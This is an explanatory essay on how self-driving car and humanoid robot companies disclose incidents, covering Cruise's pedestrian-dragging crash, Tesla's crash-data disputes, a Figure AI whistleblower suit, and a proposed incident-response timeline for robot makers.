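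It is still unclear how deliberate the omissions were. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that staff meant to mislead regulators, and pointed out that Cruise had sent NHTSA the complete video the same day. In its dispute with NHTSA, Cruise maintained that it had reviewed the crash reasonably and in good faith, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. But the criminal charge Cruise later admitted included intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Some employees also told the law firm that a colleague had been relieved when the DMV didn't notice the dragging.

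The law firm's finding deserves some caution because the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those at General Motors. Cruise's admission isn't conclusive either, because it was part of a deal that let the company avoid a trial.

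### Which failure did more damage?

The technical failure plainly did more harm to the woman. The disclosure failure did more damage to Cruise, though the evidence for this is less clear. Cruise had a software fix within about a month, but a year later it still hadn't regained enough trust to carry passengers without a driver. Losing its permit, in a suspension that Quinn Emanuel called a self-inflicted wound, mattered much more than the fines. Those totaled about $2.1 million, a trivial amount compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had put into Cruise.

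The DMV might have restricted the cars even if Cruise had told it everything on the first day, because the car's behaviour was one of its two grounds for acting. NHTSA was also looking into three other incidents involving pedestrians. A full account might not have saved Cruise's permit, but it would have let the argument focus on a fault that engineers could fix.

### Tesla's redactions, late reports and missing data

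When Tesla's robotaxis began crashing in Austin in 2025, the company asked NHTSA to withhold the written descriptions of the crashes as confidential business information, so the public could see that a crash had happened but not how. Waymo lets NHTSA publish its descriptions. When *The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for more of Tesla's crash data, Tesla argued that competitors could use it to judge how well each version of its hardware and software worked.

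In August 2025, NHTSA began checking why Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla told the agency that the cause was a fault in its data collection, which it had since fixed. Even an accidental delay of that length defeats the purpose of an early-warning system, because a fleet can receive several new software versions before regulators learn of a crash.

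The Benavides case involved a dispute over crash data. In April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs' lawyers wanted the video and sensor data that the car had saved, but Tesla said it couldn't find the data. A specialist working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer and found that the car had sent Tesla a copy within minutes of the crash. Tesla then located that copy on its servers. Tesla's lawyers called the company's handling of the data clumsy but denied that it had hidden anything.

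In August 2025 a jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Jurors don't explain such awards, so it's unclear how much the missing data contributed. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been pressing the accelerator, and said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. The practical lesson for fleet operators is that uploading a recording isn't enough if staff can't find it later.

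### Secrecy and the need to check

Outsiders need to compare crash counts for each software version to judge an update. Companies have real reasons to withhold information, and Tesla is right that rivals could learn something from these counts. But a version number doesn't reveal how the software works.

Litigation is a harder obstacle to disclosure. American courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair as proof of fault, so companies can fix their products without that counting against them. A published account of what went wrong has no such protection, so a cautious lawyer will advise saying little. Cruise and Tesla both found that missing facts can come out anyway and cost more when they do. But these two cases can't show that this usually happens, because nobody hears about the cases where the facts stay hidden. Lawmakers therefore shouldn't rely on companies to disclose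 out of self-interest.

Privacy is a good reason to keep some recordings from the public. According to colleagues, Cruise's chief executive wanted to avoid showing the woman's injuries. But the company could have protected her privacy and still told reporters that the car had dragged her.

Much of the conflict disappears if different people get different levels of detail:

| Information | Public | Regulators and investigators |
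|---|---|---|
| Sequence of events | A written account that continues until the injured person is safe | The same account, with times and sources |
| Recording | Only with the consent of those shown, or with faces and homes obscured | Every camera, uncut |
| Policy | A version number and release date | A working copy they can test |
| Exposure and human help | Totals for each version | The underlying logs |

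No company yet publishes everything in the middle column. Waymo comes closest, with crash counts, mileage and a list of the reports behind them, but it doesn't publish its numerical release targets. Tesla's best-known safety figures are miles per crash with driver assistance on, which measure the software and the person supervising it together. Neither company would tell Senator Markey how often remote helpers step in.

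### What outsiders know about humanoids

A court case has become one of the main sources of safety information about robots. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that Figure dismissed several safety proposals in its hurry to reach the market and fired him days after he raised concerns with executives. The blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* reports his allegation that the Figure 02 robot produced more than enough force in tests to fracture a human skull.

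Figure denies wrongdoing and says the dismissal was for poor performance, as Notebookcheck reported. The company has said it will discredit the allegations in court. No claim had gone to trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

Outsiders can't tell who is right about why Gruendel lost his job, but the question about force can be answered without a trial. Figure could publish the peak force and pressure for each part of the robot, the test method, and the limits its controller enforces. Buyers could then compare these figures with the pain thresholds that safety engineers already use. Gruendel announced a Figure safety centre in January 2025, and the company planned to publish quarterly reports on the centre's work, according to heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*.

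Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that Figure has since published few numbers from its deployments. A useful exception was its September 2026 announcement that its robots had completed 237 of 420 household trials (56%) in 30 unfamiliar homes. Figure deserves credit for publishing so many failures, but a buyer also needs to know whether the robots struck anyone during the trials.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* discloses that an earlier Digit had its safety controller outside the robot, so the robot would fall if communication failed. Agility later put a safety computer on board. Other makers of bipeds can learn from this, though they would learn more if they also knew how often the robots fell.

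AgiBot's researchers have described their robots' updates, human takeovers and success rates in more detail than most car companies provide about their own training, but they haven't published comparable figures for harm. Robot makers have so far disclosed more about how their machines learn than about any injuries they cause, while Waymo has done roughly the reverse.

Contracts with customers can also keep incidents private. A factory may not want competitors to see its production line, and the robot maker may not want other customers to hear about an injury. If the contract makes everything on the site confidential, the next factory could install the same control policy without being warned. Contracts should let either side report a safety incident to regulators, the injured person and every customer running an affected version. The notice can describe the fault without naming the factory.

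### The first 24 hours after a robot injures someone

A robot that switches policies between attempts, as in AgiBot's *SOP* system, could replace the policy responsible for an injury as soon as the attempt ends. Saving that policy by hand would be too slow, so the robot should automatically refuse updates after a fall, a hard contact or an emergency stop. The central computer should also keep every version it has sent out.

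Old versions of a policy take up too little storage to justify deleting them. Suppose a policy has 4 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 8 gigabytes, and the fleet gets a new version every ten minutes for ten hours a day. Keeping every version for 30 days takes about 14 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. If retraining changes only a part with 300 million parameters, storing that part of each version takes about 1 terabyte. Engineers also need the random numbers the policy used to sample its actions, because a replay may not reproduce those actions without them.

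Once someone has helped the injured person and made the robot safe, the company should do the following on the first day:

1. *Put one person in charge.* More than 200 Cruise employees passed through its online "war room", but nobody took responsibility for telling every agency the same thing.
2. *Secure the evidence.* Copy the logs, camera views and all the robot's software, and keep the recording out of training until someone has reviewed it.
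3. *Talk to the witnesses.* Cruise waited more than a week to interview its remote helpers, one of whom recalled seeing and hearing bumps.
4. *Restrict the fleet.* Stop the task on every robot that could make the same mistake.
5. *Tell officials in words, then show them everything.* Start with the worst known fact. Play the recording from before the first contact until the person is free, send a copy, and ask the officials to confirm that they have seen the end.

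Fourth, a robot company should keep the task switched off until it can explain why the second movement won't happen again. This step will be the hardest to accept. On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it because of the cars' overall record, and the chief executive reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event. It was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. That mileage was evidence of how rarely someone ends up under a car, but not of what the car would do the next time someone did.

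### The first week and the first quarter

During the first week, engineers should replay the incident with the saved policy and search the fleet's logs for similar movements that hurt nobody. The company should warn other customers, correct every statement that proved wrong, and send the correction to everyone who received the original. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a senior safety official or engineer and a regulatory lawyer both approve each crash report. At least one of them should watch the whole recording before approving the report, so that a misunderstood chat message doesn't lead the company to report "no updates".

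Within three months, the company should publish its findings, including the cause, the fix, the tests of that fix and anything it still doesn't know. This deadline is realistic, since Quinn Emanuel took 91 days to interview 88 people and collect more than 205,000 documents. An outside investigator should also speak to the injured person, the customer and the regulators, and should be free to publish without the company's approval. If the company later finds its account was wrong, it should correct it.

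### Who can make a robot company talk?

Robot makers have the same duty as car companies to give a full account of an incident, and they should also correct any false statements and describe the worst part in words. Saving the exact policy matters more for robots that retrain than for cars, because a car company that releases frozen versions usually has the old one on file. Recordings need different treatment, since a video from someone's bedroom may identify a whole family even with their faces obscured. The maker should ask the family before publishing any of it, and should still publish the written account if they refuse.

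Officials can also take away a self-driving car company's permit. Cruise had strong reasons to be candid and still wasn't, and most robot makers don't even need a permit. Until they do, their customers have the most leverage. A supermarket chain can insist on a contract that lets it stop every robot after an injury, see the complete recording and have an outside expert test the saved policy. A family buying one robot can't negotiate such terms, so consumer regulators will have to require them.
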